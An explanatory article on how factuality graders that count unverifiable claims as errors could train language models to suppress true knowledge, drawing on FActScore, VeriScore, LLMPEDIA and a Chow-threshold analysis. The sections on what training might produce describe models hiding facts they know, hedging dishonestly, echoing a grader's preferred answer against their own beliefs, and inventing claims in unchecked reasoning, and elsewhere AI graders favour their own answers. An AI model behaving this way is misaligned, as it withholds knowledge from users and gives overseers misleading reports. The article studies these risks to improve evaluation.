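# Penalizing Unverifiable Claims and the Risk of Training Models to Hide True Knowledge

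## What does it mean to penalize a claim because it cannot be checked?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from scores. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Graders often encounter claims they cannot verify, and many count these as errors. Developers accept this because it discourages models from making things up. But it also lowers a model's score for every correct claim the grader fails to confirm, so such training might teach models to withhold things they know. Direct experiments on this are lacking, so the evidence comes from theory and from related settings, such as tests of finished models and training on similar rewards.

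In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and two other systems for short biographies, split each biography into single statements, and paid fact-checkers to compare every statement with English Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its statements that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. Wikipedia didn't mention the book, so the fact-checkers marked the statement as not supported, just as they would have marked a made-up title. But the book exists, and Min and colleagues found it on Google Books when they rechecked thirty unsupported statements about little-known people against the whole web. They found support for three of the thirty.

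### How a score changes a model

FActScore is a test, and nobody trained ChatGPT on its result. Developers have since used similar scores to train models through reinforcement learning. The model receives a question and produces several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The grader gives each answer a number, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) states the usual objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model, typically a copy of the model from before this training.

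The procedure doesn't pass on the reason for a score. If the verdict on Wardere's memoir had been a reward, the update would have made that sentence less likely and weakened whatever tendencies in the model helped produce it. Those might include inventing books or recalling books that Wikipedia leaves out. A single low score can't separate the two, so which one training weakens more will depend on the other examples.

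Small choices in the reward can shape what a model mentions, apart from whether it gets things right. One design in *Only Say What You Know* checks each claim in a response against retrieved evidence, and adds terms for detail and relevance because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a similar reward that gives relevance almost no weight. That reward rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the question.

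For many questions, no program can compute a reward, so people rate the answers. People are slow, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgments and do most of the scoring. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with leading its invention at OpenAI. A reward model can reproduce its raters' limits. If the raters marked down statements they could not find in any source, the reward model may learn to mark down statements that look hard to find, without checking whether they can be found.

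One correct sentence is weak evidence that ChatGPT "knew" about the memoir, since a fluent guess is sometimes right, although a full title with its subtitle is hard to guess. The evidence is stronger if the model gives the same answer under many different wordings, if it uses the fact to answer other questions, or if researchers can detect the fact in the model's internal activity. Latent knowledge is what a model represents about the world that its overseer cannot observe directly. The overseer here means the people responsible for the training, together with their graders and tools.

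Suppose that after further training the model never mentions the memoir again. It may have lost the information, or it may still have it and reveal it when someone asks who wrote *Cut*. Only the second case is suppression, where the model no longer states something it can still be shown to know. The difference matters because an overseer may be able to recover suppressed knowledge but not lost knowledge.

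Honesty needs to be separated from truthfulness for a similar reason. A truthful answer is true, while an honest answer reports what the model believes, meaning only what it represents as true. A model that repeats a common misconception it believes is honest but wrong. A model that represents the memoir as real but replies that it knows of no books by Wardere is dishonest, yet a grader relying on Wikipedia would not mark it down.

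### Confirmed, refuted, unresolved

FActScore used one label, "not supported", both for statements that Wikipedia contradicted and for statements that it left out. Many later graders separate the two. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another model sort a sample of the claims into supported, refuted and insufficient. Under their instructions, a missing mention never counts as a refutation. In their example, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives the year as 1850, but insufficient if the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs. In 2.3% of the grading model's initial "refuted" verdicts, its own explanation described only a missing mention, and software corrected those verdicts.

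On randomly chosen subjects that Wikipedia covers, the grader confirmed 68.4% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. Without the "unresolved" verdict, a grader would have reported nearly a third of the claims as errors.

Saeed and Razniewski lean towards the view that most of that unresolved third is knowledge. As the articles moved from familiar subjects to remote ones, the unresolved share rose from 4% to 43% while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below, and they conclude that the evaluation fails to capture what the model has encoded. This does not follow, because invented details about an obscure subject would also be missing from Wikipedia and would also be counted as unresolved. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, is more careful. It says that the unresolved claims may be rare knowledge or plausible invention, and that the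 evidence is not enough to determine which.

Other graders deliberately group unsupported claims with contradicted ones. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines "refute" to cover both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which a thorough search finds no support. The paper justifies this by the burden of proof, since non-acceptance is the starting position until evidence shifts it, as with a null hypothesis in statistics. It adds that the verdict concerns whether there are grounds for accepting the claim and does not assert that the claim is false.

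That rule is sensible for someone curating a database but riskier as a reward, because the training program receives the number without the explanation. The rule also depends heavily on the word "thorough". Ai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 406 molecular biology claims for which expert-curated databases supplied the right verdict. The model agreed with the databases on 60.3% of the claims when given one expert-chosen abstract, and on 52.2% when given five abstracts from a simple search. In both conditions it refuted too many claims because it had failed to find explicit support for them.

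Even the label "unresolved" covers different kinds of claims. In *OpenFC* (2026), "not enough information" covers claims that are too vague to test, claims with no reliable evidence and claims with only indirect evidence, while conflicting evidence gets a separate label. *Fact-check?* (2026) includes a prompt written for an AI search service that judges social-media posts. The prompt allows the answer "cannot determine" for jokes and opinions as well as for real claims that lack adequate evidence.

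For training, the most useful distinction is between claims that are uncheckable and claims that are merely unchecked, which could be settled with more effort. For example, the search-based system PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. The fact-checkers for FActScore marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page did not mention it, but the page on *Românul*, one click away, did.

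Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a single claim in an AI-written research report can take hours to verify, and that one report may contain hundreds. They hid claims with known answers in material they gave to PhD-level specialists working in their own fields. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly without help, and 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers. The claims were checkable all along, but the specialists needed help to check them reliably.

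A claim is uncheckable if the overseer currently has no way to determine whether it is true. Which claims are uncheckable changes with the methods available, and Saeed and Razniewski note that a claim unverifiable today may be confirmed or refuted later.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A false negative occurs when a grader rejects a true claim. When a grader penalizes unresolved claims, the number of false negatives this produces depends on its confirmation rate, *v*, which is the probability that it confirms a claim given that the claim is true.

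Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and the grader never confirms a false one. If the grader confirms 95% of the true claims (*v* = 0.95), it leaves 45 of them unconfirmed alongside the 100 false ones, so about 31% of the claims it penalizes are true. If *v* is 0.5, it leaves 450 true claims unconfirmed, and the figure is 82%. If a share *p* of the model's claims is true, the true share among the unconfirmed ones is *p*(1 − *v*) / (*p*(1 − *v*) + 1 − *p*). A failed search is therefore good evidence against a claim if the source is nearly complete, but hardly any evidence if the source is patchy.

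Absence from Wikipedia is plausibly stronger evidence against some of the claims in FActScore than against others. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. Film pages usually list their notable cast, so the omission is evidence against the claim. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out. Min and colleagues put both statements in the same category of error.

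Most work on preventing invented facts focuses on the danger of accepting falsehoods, for decent reasons. A reader may act on a false claim and later complain, but nobody complains about a true claim that training has removed, because nobody sees it. Some evidence also favours strictness. When Min and colleagues rechecked thirty unsupported statements against the whole web, twenty-seven remained unsupported. Graders also miss falsehoods. Four fifths of the claims that Huang and colleagues hid contained deliberate errors, so many of the specialists' mistakes were probably failures to catch these errors.

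Designers therefore bias their graders toward giving less credit when the verdict is uncertain. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether quotations from clinical guidelines support a model's claims, and its prompt tells the grader to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit when two verdicts are equally justified. This is easy to defend in medicine. But such a bias mainly penalizes knowledge that is obscure, new or slow to look up, which readers have the fewest other ways to find.

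### What an overseer can get at

In 2020 Christiano described an obstacle to checking claims that is more fundamental than a gap in Wikipedia. He called it inaccessible information. Suppose a model predicts very well what Alice will say next. Its trainers can score each prediction by waiting for her to speak. To predict so well, the model may have built up a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but if the trainers ask it "What is Alice thinking?", they have nothing to score the answer against. Her thoughts are therefore inaccessible information, whereas what she says is accessible.

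Under Christiano's definition, information can become accessible in two ways. It can be checked directly, using other information that is already accessible, or it can be reached by transfer, because the simplest model that gives the checkable answers may also give some uncheckable ones correctly. For instance, a model trained to forecast the next hour or day might also forecast the next year. Information is accessible if some chain of these two steps leads to it, so an uncheckable answer is not always inaccessible. Christiano considers transfer unreliable and expects little of it in Alice's case. Turning an internal picture of her thoughts into an understandable description takes extra machinery, and training on what she says does not push the model to develop it.

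Trainers also can't safely rely on asking for explanations that sound right. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a beginner's guide to Christiano's idea, gives the example of a model that correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true explanation is that Bob refuses it every third day. A false explanation, that Bob refuses it on cold days and today is cold, sounds better. A rater who rewards the more convincing explanation therefore penalizes the true one. The guide relays Christiano's suggestion that trainers take great care not to penalize honest answers, and judge between two answers only when confident that one is better. A grader that followed this suggestion would not penalize a claim merely because it was unresolved. Getting a model to report its own beliefs is a further problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

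Rejecting everything one cannot understand also has a downside. In a podcast interview, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no one understands. People can approve the design and see how it turns out, or reject it because they do not understand it. If they always reject such proposals, Christiano said, they permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do for them. He was talking about plans, which have consequences people can observe, but there is nothing to observe when a model has stopped making a claim.

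### What training might produce

Penalizing unresolved claims could change a model's behaviour in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse because each can raise the score.

The model may leave the claim out or decline to answer. Under FActScore, a biography with ten statements, nine of them supported, scores 90%. Removing the unsupported statement raises the score to 100%, whether that statement was false or just missing from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts. In general, how much a model gains this way depends on the exact scoring rule.

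The model may hedge and write that Wardere "may have" published a memoir. Saeed and Razniewski's instructions for extracting claims skip hedged language, so a grader of that design would never judge a hedged claim. Hedging is honest when it matches the model's own uncertainty, but if the model represents the book as a near certainty, the hedge hides what it knows while appearing modest.

Agreement with the grader is harder to notice, because the answer leaves nothing out and gets a high score. The model gives the answer its grader would judge correct, even when it internally represents something else as true. For example, it would give Bob's cold day as the reason, or repeat a Wikipedia error that it had the information to correct.

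The last possibility is that the model confidently invents claims wherever no one checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason, a program typically checks only the final answer to a problem. *FARCA* (2026) points out that a chain of reasoning can contain guesses or fabricated claims and still earn a reward if the final answer is correct. Strictly checking other text does not prevent this. If training checks a model's biographies strictly but not its reasoning, the model could learn to leave a real book out of a biography and still make one up in its reasoning.

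## How often do graders mark correct claims as errors?

The amount of true knowledge a strict grader penalizes depends on its confirmation rate, *v*, the share of true claims that it confirms. For open-ended writing, *v* is hard to measure because researchers would have to find out which of the unconfirmed claims are true. They have studied it indirectly by counting the claims that automated fact-checkers leave unconfirmed, having people recheck the rejections, and comparing how programs and experts mark exam-style answers.

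Most of these studies graded finished models, so they measure the graders directly but not how training with those graders affects a model. However, some training methods already use these graders as rewards. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, by Amatya and colleagues, describes three such methods. FLAME ranks answers by their FActScore, FactAlign uses a later fact-checker called SAFE, and FactGRPO builds its reward from the claim counts of a third fact-checker, VeriScore.

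### Inside an automated fact-checker

An automated fact-checker for long answers works in three stages, and a true claim can be lost at any of them. The one in *LLMPEDIA* is typical. First, a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from an article, each stating one fact and naming its subject so that it makes sense alone. A program then searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording can't influence the results. It fetches either the subject's full Wikipedia page or up to three pages from a list of 133 vetted websites. Finally, the language model compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict.

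When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, it extracted identical lists of claims both times for fewer than half of the answers. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore turned the sentence introducing a list of her singles into a claim and marked it as unsupported. It marked bare song titles from the list as supported, though they assert nothing.

The choice of evidence matters more. Amatya and colleagues checked one set of biography claims twice with the same verifier, first against web search results and then against passages from each subject's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, and few others. For an untrained Llama model from Meta, the average share of supported claims in a biography fell from 35% to 14%. If the claims with web support are true, then *v* for the Wikipedia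 check was only about 0.4 on those claims. The figure may be somewhat higher for full Wikipedia articles, because the verifier saw only short passages picked out by a keyword search. Even so, changing the source moved the scores more than any of the five training methods in the study did.

### What happens to a claim the evidence does not address

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced FActScore's Wikipedia lookup with Google Search and added a step that sets aside claims irrelevant to the question. This should leave fewer claims without evidence, but SAFE kept FActScore's two-way verdict, so those that remain still count as "not supported". VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) uses an extractor that is meant to pick out only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and hypothetical statements.

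Accounts of VeriScore's labels differ. Saeed and Razniewski say it uses the same three labels as they do, while Amatya and colleagues treat it as a two-label grader that gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. Both descriptions can be right, because a grader can use three labels but score two of them the same way. Amatya and colleagues define precision as *S*/*T*, where *S* is the number of claims in an answer that the evidence supports and *T* is the total number of claims. A claim labelled "insufficient" adds one to *T* and nothing to *S*, just as a refuted claim does, so a third label protects unresolved claims only if the scoring formula treats them differently from refuted ones.

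The precision formula in *LLMPEDIA* divides the number of supported claims by the total number of supported and refuted claims, leaving out unresolved ones. In GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the grader supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. Precision is therefore about 98%, but it would be 68.4% if unresolved claims counted as errors. These figures come from the 567 articles with a matching Wikipedia page in a random sample of 1,000 that Saeed and Razniewski drew from about a million.

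With two labels, the 30.5% of claims that the grader could not resolve count as errors along with the 1.2% it judged false, so the error rate is about 32%. With three labels, only the 1.2% count as errors, which is 1.7% of the claims the grader resolved. (Saeed and Razniewski report a precision of 97.1%, or 2.9% errors, because they average over articles rather than claims.) The error rate changes more than tenfold even though the articles, evidence and verdicts are the same.

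Neither figure is the share of claims that are false. If *x* is the share of unresolved claims that are true, and the grader's other verdicts are right, the confirmation rate *v* is 68.4 / (68.4 + 30.5*x*). If every unresolved claim is true, *v* is 0.69, and 96% of the claims that a two-label grader penalizes are true. If half are true, *v* is 0.82, and 48% of the penalized claims are true. If none are true, *v* is 1, and the grader penalizes only false claims. The verdicts alone are compatible with all three cases.

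Other results in *LLMPEDIA* suggest that *x* is well below 1. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote on the same 1,000 subjects, so the gaps in Wikipedia were the same for all three. The grader supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama's, and the precision figures imply that it left roughly 10% and 17% unresolved. If all the unresolved claims were true but missing from Wikipedia, it would be odd for Llama to have so many more of them, unless it included more obscure facts. The simpler explanation is that Llama made more things up, especially as the grader also refuted more of its claims.

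GPT-5-mini's unresolved share also fell in a separate test on 500 articles, where the model first drafted a sheet of facts to which it assigned a confidence of at least 0.75 and then wrote the article. The unresolved share dropped from 6.0% to 3.4%, and the refuted share from 4.5% to 3.6%. One would expect this if some of the unresolved claims had been guesses, but models may also be more confident about facts that Wikipedia covers well.

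Adding sources does not solve the problem. The vetted websites provided usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page. The grader marked 57.6% of the claims about those 311 as supported, 0.6% as refuted and 41.8% as unresolved.

### Rereading the evidence

A grader can also have the right evidence and fail to see that it supports the claim. Someone has to reread the evidence to detect this error, because the verdicts alone are not enough.

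Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with human judgments, as part of a study in which they also retrained models with five published methods. They drew 300 claims from the answers of six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two thirds of them from biographies. Two of the researchers independently read each claim alongside up to ten web search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdict. They were not allowed to use their own knowledge. They could mark a claim as supported by the evidence or contradicted by it, or say they could not tell.

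Checking the claims was difficult even for people with time to read. Both annotators thought 24 of the 300 items were not claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim.

Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. For the other 35% of the rejections, both annotators found support in the search results that VeriScore had missed. "Cannot tell" counted as unsupported, so the 35% includes no claims that the evidence failed to settle. The remaining 65% mixes false claims with claims that the search results left open, some of which may be true. So about a third of the rejected claims in this sample were true, and possibly more, as long as the web pages were right.

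The estimate is rough. Judging from the published percentages, it includes only about 80 rejected claims. Amatya and colleagues also balanced the sample between relevant and irrelevant claims, so its proportions may not match those of ordinary answers. The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0 and rejected 15.6. If the sample's proportions did hold for these biographies, the evidence would support about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones, or 17.1 in all. VeriScore would then confirm 68% of the claims that its evidence supports, and *v* would be even lower, because the web search must have missed the evidence for some true claims.

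Saeed and Razniewski found fewer such mistakes in their own grader. An annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "insufficient" ones. By this count, the grader overlooked support for at most two of the 33 "insufficient" claims. This check was more lenient, though, because the annotator saw each verdict before judging it. The published counts are also inconsistent, because they show the annotator labeling only 24 claims "refuted" but agreeing with 27 of the grader's "refuted" verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski report that disagreements over "refuted" verdicts were typically about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it. The grader made this mistake even though its instructions explained the distinction with examples.

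Graders that reject claims for being off-topic show a similar pattern. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, an AI relevance filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed. Song and colleagues had earlier argued that SAFE's relevance step discards many claims that deserve checking.

### Claims that people check by hand

People who check claims by hand also leave many of them unresolved, so automation alone doesn't explain the unresolved claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. Three professional annotators then checked the resulting 1,913 claims. For each claim, they could consult up to ten web pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, which included those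 of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies.

The checking cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer, which contained 11.3 claims. Reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands of answers, so developers have good reason to use programs instead.

The annotators found support for 48.6% of the claims and refuted 13.1%. They lacked enough information to decide on 29.2%, and the remaining 9.1% were opinions or other statements that cannot be true or false. Only two claims had no page to consult, so empty searches don't explain the unresolved share. Niwa and colleagues counted a claim as resolved if one annotator found evidence for or against it and the other two did not. In most of the unresolved cases, then, three paid professionals had looked through the same pages and none had found anything decisive.

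Many of these claims probably could have been checked but weren't. Niwa and colleagues left out PDF files because reading dozens of pages per document would have cost too much. They also kept only the approved pages from the top 30 search results. A fact that appears only in a ministry's PDF report would therefore have stayed unresolved.

The unresolved claims were not necessarily mostly true, either. Of the claims that the annotators could settle, 21% were false, compared with less than 2% in GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles. The questions were about rumours, and many of the models that answered them were several years old. The table below compares the two scoring schemes, leaving out the opinions in the Japanese data. Its last column gives an upper limit, calculated as if every unresolved claim were true and the graders' other verdicts were right. The lower limit is zero in each row.

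| Claims | Supported | Refuted | Unresolved | Errors with two labels | Errors with three labels | Most that could be true among two-label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, subjects in Wikipedia (*LLMPEDIA*) | 68% | 1% | 31% | 32% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5-mini, subjects not in Wikipedia (*LLMPEDIA*) | 58% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 1% | 99% |
| Eleven models, Japanese rumours (Niwa and colleagues) | 53% | 14% | 32% | 47% | 14% | 69% |

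Niwa and colleagues then had six AI models grade the same claims. They measured the results with macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives the three labels equal weight. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the exact passage that had decided the annotators' verdict, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find that passage among up to ten pages. The two commercial models still did well when they had to search, but most of the smaller open models did not.

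The open models also made the opposite mistake of accepting unsupported claims. LLM-jp-4's rate of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93% when the prompt included the question and the full answer along with the claim, even though the deciding passage was also in the prompt. Niwa and colleagues suggest that such models treat the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. A grader's tendency to reject true claims can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt as well as on the model.

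### Checkers for mathematics and engineering

In mathematics and science, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, not on the individual claims. The overseer knows the right answer, so a false negative can occur only when the checker fails to recognize a correct answer, for instance when the reference is 0.5 and the model writes 1/2. *TinyV* (2025) studies such false negatives in mathematical training and proposes a checker that made rewards more accurate and training faster.

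*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,250 engineering problems, generated by a program that also computes the correct answers. Its checker accepts a number within 0.2% of the correct value and allows for differences in units and for rounding in the last digit. To test the checker, two engineering experts each reviewed 144 of its verdicts on answers by five strong models. Of their 86 readings of "incorrect" verdicts, 75 confirmed the verdict, 3 called the answer partly correct and 8 called it correct, so about 9% of the rejections were mistaken. Verdicts of "partially correct", which earn half the credit, were much less reliable. The experts called the answer fully correct in 18 of 36 readings and incorrect in 9.

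The checker marked some correct answers wrong because they were lists of numbers that ended with an index, which it treated as the answer. It marked others wrong because they said "yes" instead of giving the expected label, such as "laminar". Some answers received only half credit because the model had hedged the label or added the criteria for it. This is a small example of a grader penalizing a model for how it expressed something true.

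Although 9% of the checker's rejections were wrong, it probably rejected a much smaller share of correct answers, because it rejected few answers overall. In the main evaluation, it marked only 126 of the five best models' 11,250 answers incorrect. If 9% of those 126 were in fact correct, it rejected about 11 of roughly 11,000 correct answers, and *v* was about 0.999. (This estimate ignores partial credit, and the experts read answers from a run with different settings, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.) VeriScore's rejections were wrong about four times as often in the audit, but the larger difference is that it rejected more than half of the claims in the untrained model's biographies.

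The checker did worse on answers that were not used to design it. For problems that ask for a formula, Gull and colleagues wrote a rule to recognize equivalent ways of writing it. The rule recognized 99% of the answers that experts considered correct among those used to finalize it, but only 84% on 30 later expert readings.

Grading the steps of a solution adds another kind of false negative. Gull and colleagues also measure how many of the reference solution's intermediate quantities a model states, and an AI judge rules on those that a program cannot find. Experts reviewed "missing" rulings, and in a third of their reviews they found that the model had taken a route that didn't need the quantity. One correct derivation earned a third of the available score because it bypassed two of three intermediate results. Using this measure as a reward would penalize valid methods that differ from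 the reference solution's.

A language model usually grades short factual answers against a reference answer, and the choice of grader can affect the scores. Amatya and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and up to a third of the labels changed. The untrained Llama model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts such as names and dates, the same change shifted the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

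### Raters who are out of their depth

Human raters produce many of the judgments that reward models learn from, and they encounter claims they can't assess. They could reject such a claim, accept it, decline to judge it or follow someone else's opinion. Their choice seems to depend a good deal on their instructions.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge answers by five AI models to 3,800 medical questions, with a reference answer on the screen. The physicians could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. If an answer was too vague for anyone to establish that it was correct, they were instructed to mark it incorrect rather than abstain.

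The physicians abstained more often on harder questions. The median abstention rate was 2.7% on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Individuals varied widely, and a quarter of them abstained on more than 41% of the hardest questions. Without the option to abstain, they would have had to mark each of these cases "correct" or "incorrect", and we can't tell from the study which they would have chosen.

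Philipp and colleagues gave nine AI graders the same instructions, and seven of them abstained in at most 0.51% of cases. Two of the seven, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained more often, but their abstentions had little to do with difficulty. Better knowledge does not explain why the AI graders abstained so rarely. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the physicians' majority verdict, agreeing with it on 87.8% of the answers, while an individual physician agreed with the majority of the others on 88.3%. The model was thus about as accurate as one doctor, but it gave a definite verdict even on answers that doctors would have declined to judge.

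The physicians also disagreed with one another, and any two of them agreed on only about 84% of the answers on average, even though they could see the reference answer. When two raters disagree, one of them is wrong, but not necessarily the one who rejected the answer. The AI graders showed a clearer bias. Four of the five that had also supplied answers rated their own 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did. An answer's chance of being marked correct therefore depended partly on which model wrote it and which model graded it.

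In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared specialists with near-specialists. They hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to assess long AI-written reports on computer science questions. In the near-expert condition, the annotators chose existing questions close to their field. In the deep-expert condition, they wrote their own questions on topics they knew in depth, typically from their research.

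The annotators then reviewed cases where they had disagreed with an AI judge about whether a paragraph was relevant. They saw the judge's reasons and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's answer as a matter of opinion. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer in only about 15 to 17% of cases. In the rest, near-experts tended to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective.

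This study is small, with 20 questions in one condition and 25 in the other, and the follow-up concerned relevance rather than truth. Still, it suggests that raters near the limits of their knowledge may defer to a confident AI judge where a specialist would not. Greater expertise did not always make raters more lenient or bring them closer to the judge. On whether citations fully supported a report's claims, agreement with the AI judge fell from 63% among near-experts to 53% among deep experts. Hwang and colleagues think that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how much support a claim needs.

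Specialists working alone can also accept too much, as those in the study by Huang and colleagues probably did when they missed planted errors. None of these studies found that raters habitually reject claims they cannot verify. When unverifiable claims were counted as errors, it was usually because of a rule, such as the physicians' instruction to mark vague answers incorrect or VeriScore's practice of counting unsettled claims as unsupported.

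## When does the scoring rule make silence the better choice?

A rule that counts unconfirmed claims as errors pushes a model towards silence only if silence scores higher on average than speaking. That depends on the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, and on how often the grader confirms true claims. For simple rules, a short calculation shows which option scores higher. The result is only indirect evidence about training, because a trained model may not adopt the highest-scoring behaviour.

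### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, because "I don't know" always earns zero, while some answer must have at least a small chance of being right. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point.

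Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders and a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some invented facts would earn a 5 or 6.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

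### Chow's threshold

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose taking off points for wrong answers. Some exams have long done this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. They cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow for the idea of penalizing errors so that a system will sometimes abstain. Chow's paper is about recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as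 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They call this an open rubric. To test it, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models, with and without a simple safeguard against made-up answers, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

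When the prompt didn't mention the scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would therefore leave the safeguard out. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (When errors cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

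Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's average score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. The models answered too often, at least on this test, which is a good reason to want penalties. However, Kalai and colleagues only changed the prompts of finished models, so the experiment does not show what training with such penalties would do.

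### Counting unconfirmed claims as wrong

Chow's threshold assumes that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. That is reasonable for SimpleQA, which has a reference answer for every question, but not for fact-checkers that search for evidence to check claims in open-ended writing. Kalai and colleagues mention that AI graders make mistakes and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. They do not cover the case where a grader fails to recognize true claims, but the threshold calculation is easy to extend to it.

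Suppose the grader confirms true claims at rate *v*, never confirms a false one, and counts every unconfirmed claim as wrong. A claim then has probability *pv* of earning its point, so its average score is *pv* − λ(1 − *pv*). Making the claim scores better than silence on average only when *pv*, the model's confidence multiplied by the confirmation rate, exceeds Chow's threshold of λ/(1 + λ).

If a confirmed claim earns 1 point, an unconfirmed claim loses 1, and silence earns 0, a claim that is almost certainly true can still have a negative expected score. For example, a claim about an obscure subject may be 99% likely to be true, but if the grader confirms only 30% of true claims like it, its chance of confirmation is 0.297 and its expected score is 0.297 − 0.703, or −0.406. The expected score is 0.57 − 0.43, or +0.14, for a claim about a famous subject that is 60% likely to be true and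 has a confirmation rate of 95%. A model that maximizes its expected score would make this less certain claim and leave out the one it is almost sure of.

When *v* is below the threshold, silence scores better at any level of confidence. Even if *p* is 1, the chance of confirmation is only *v*, so this happens whenever λ is greater than *v*/(1 − *v*). The table applies this condition to three of the confirmation rates estimated earlier.

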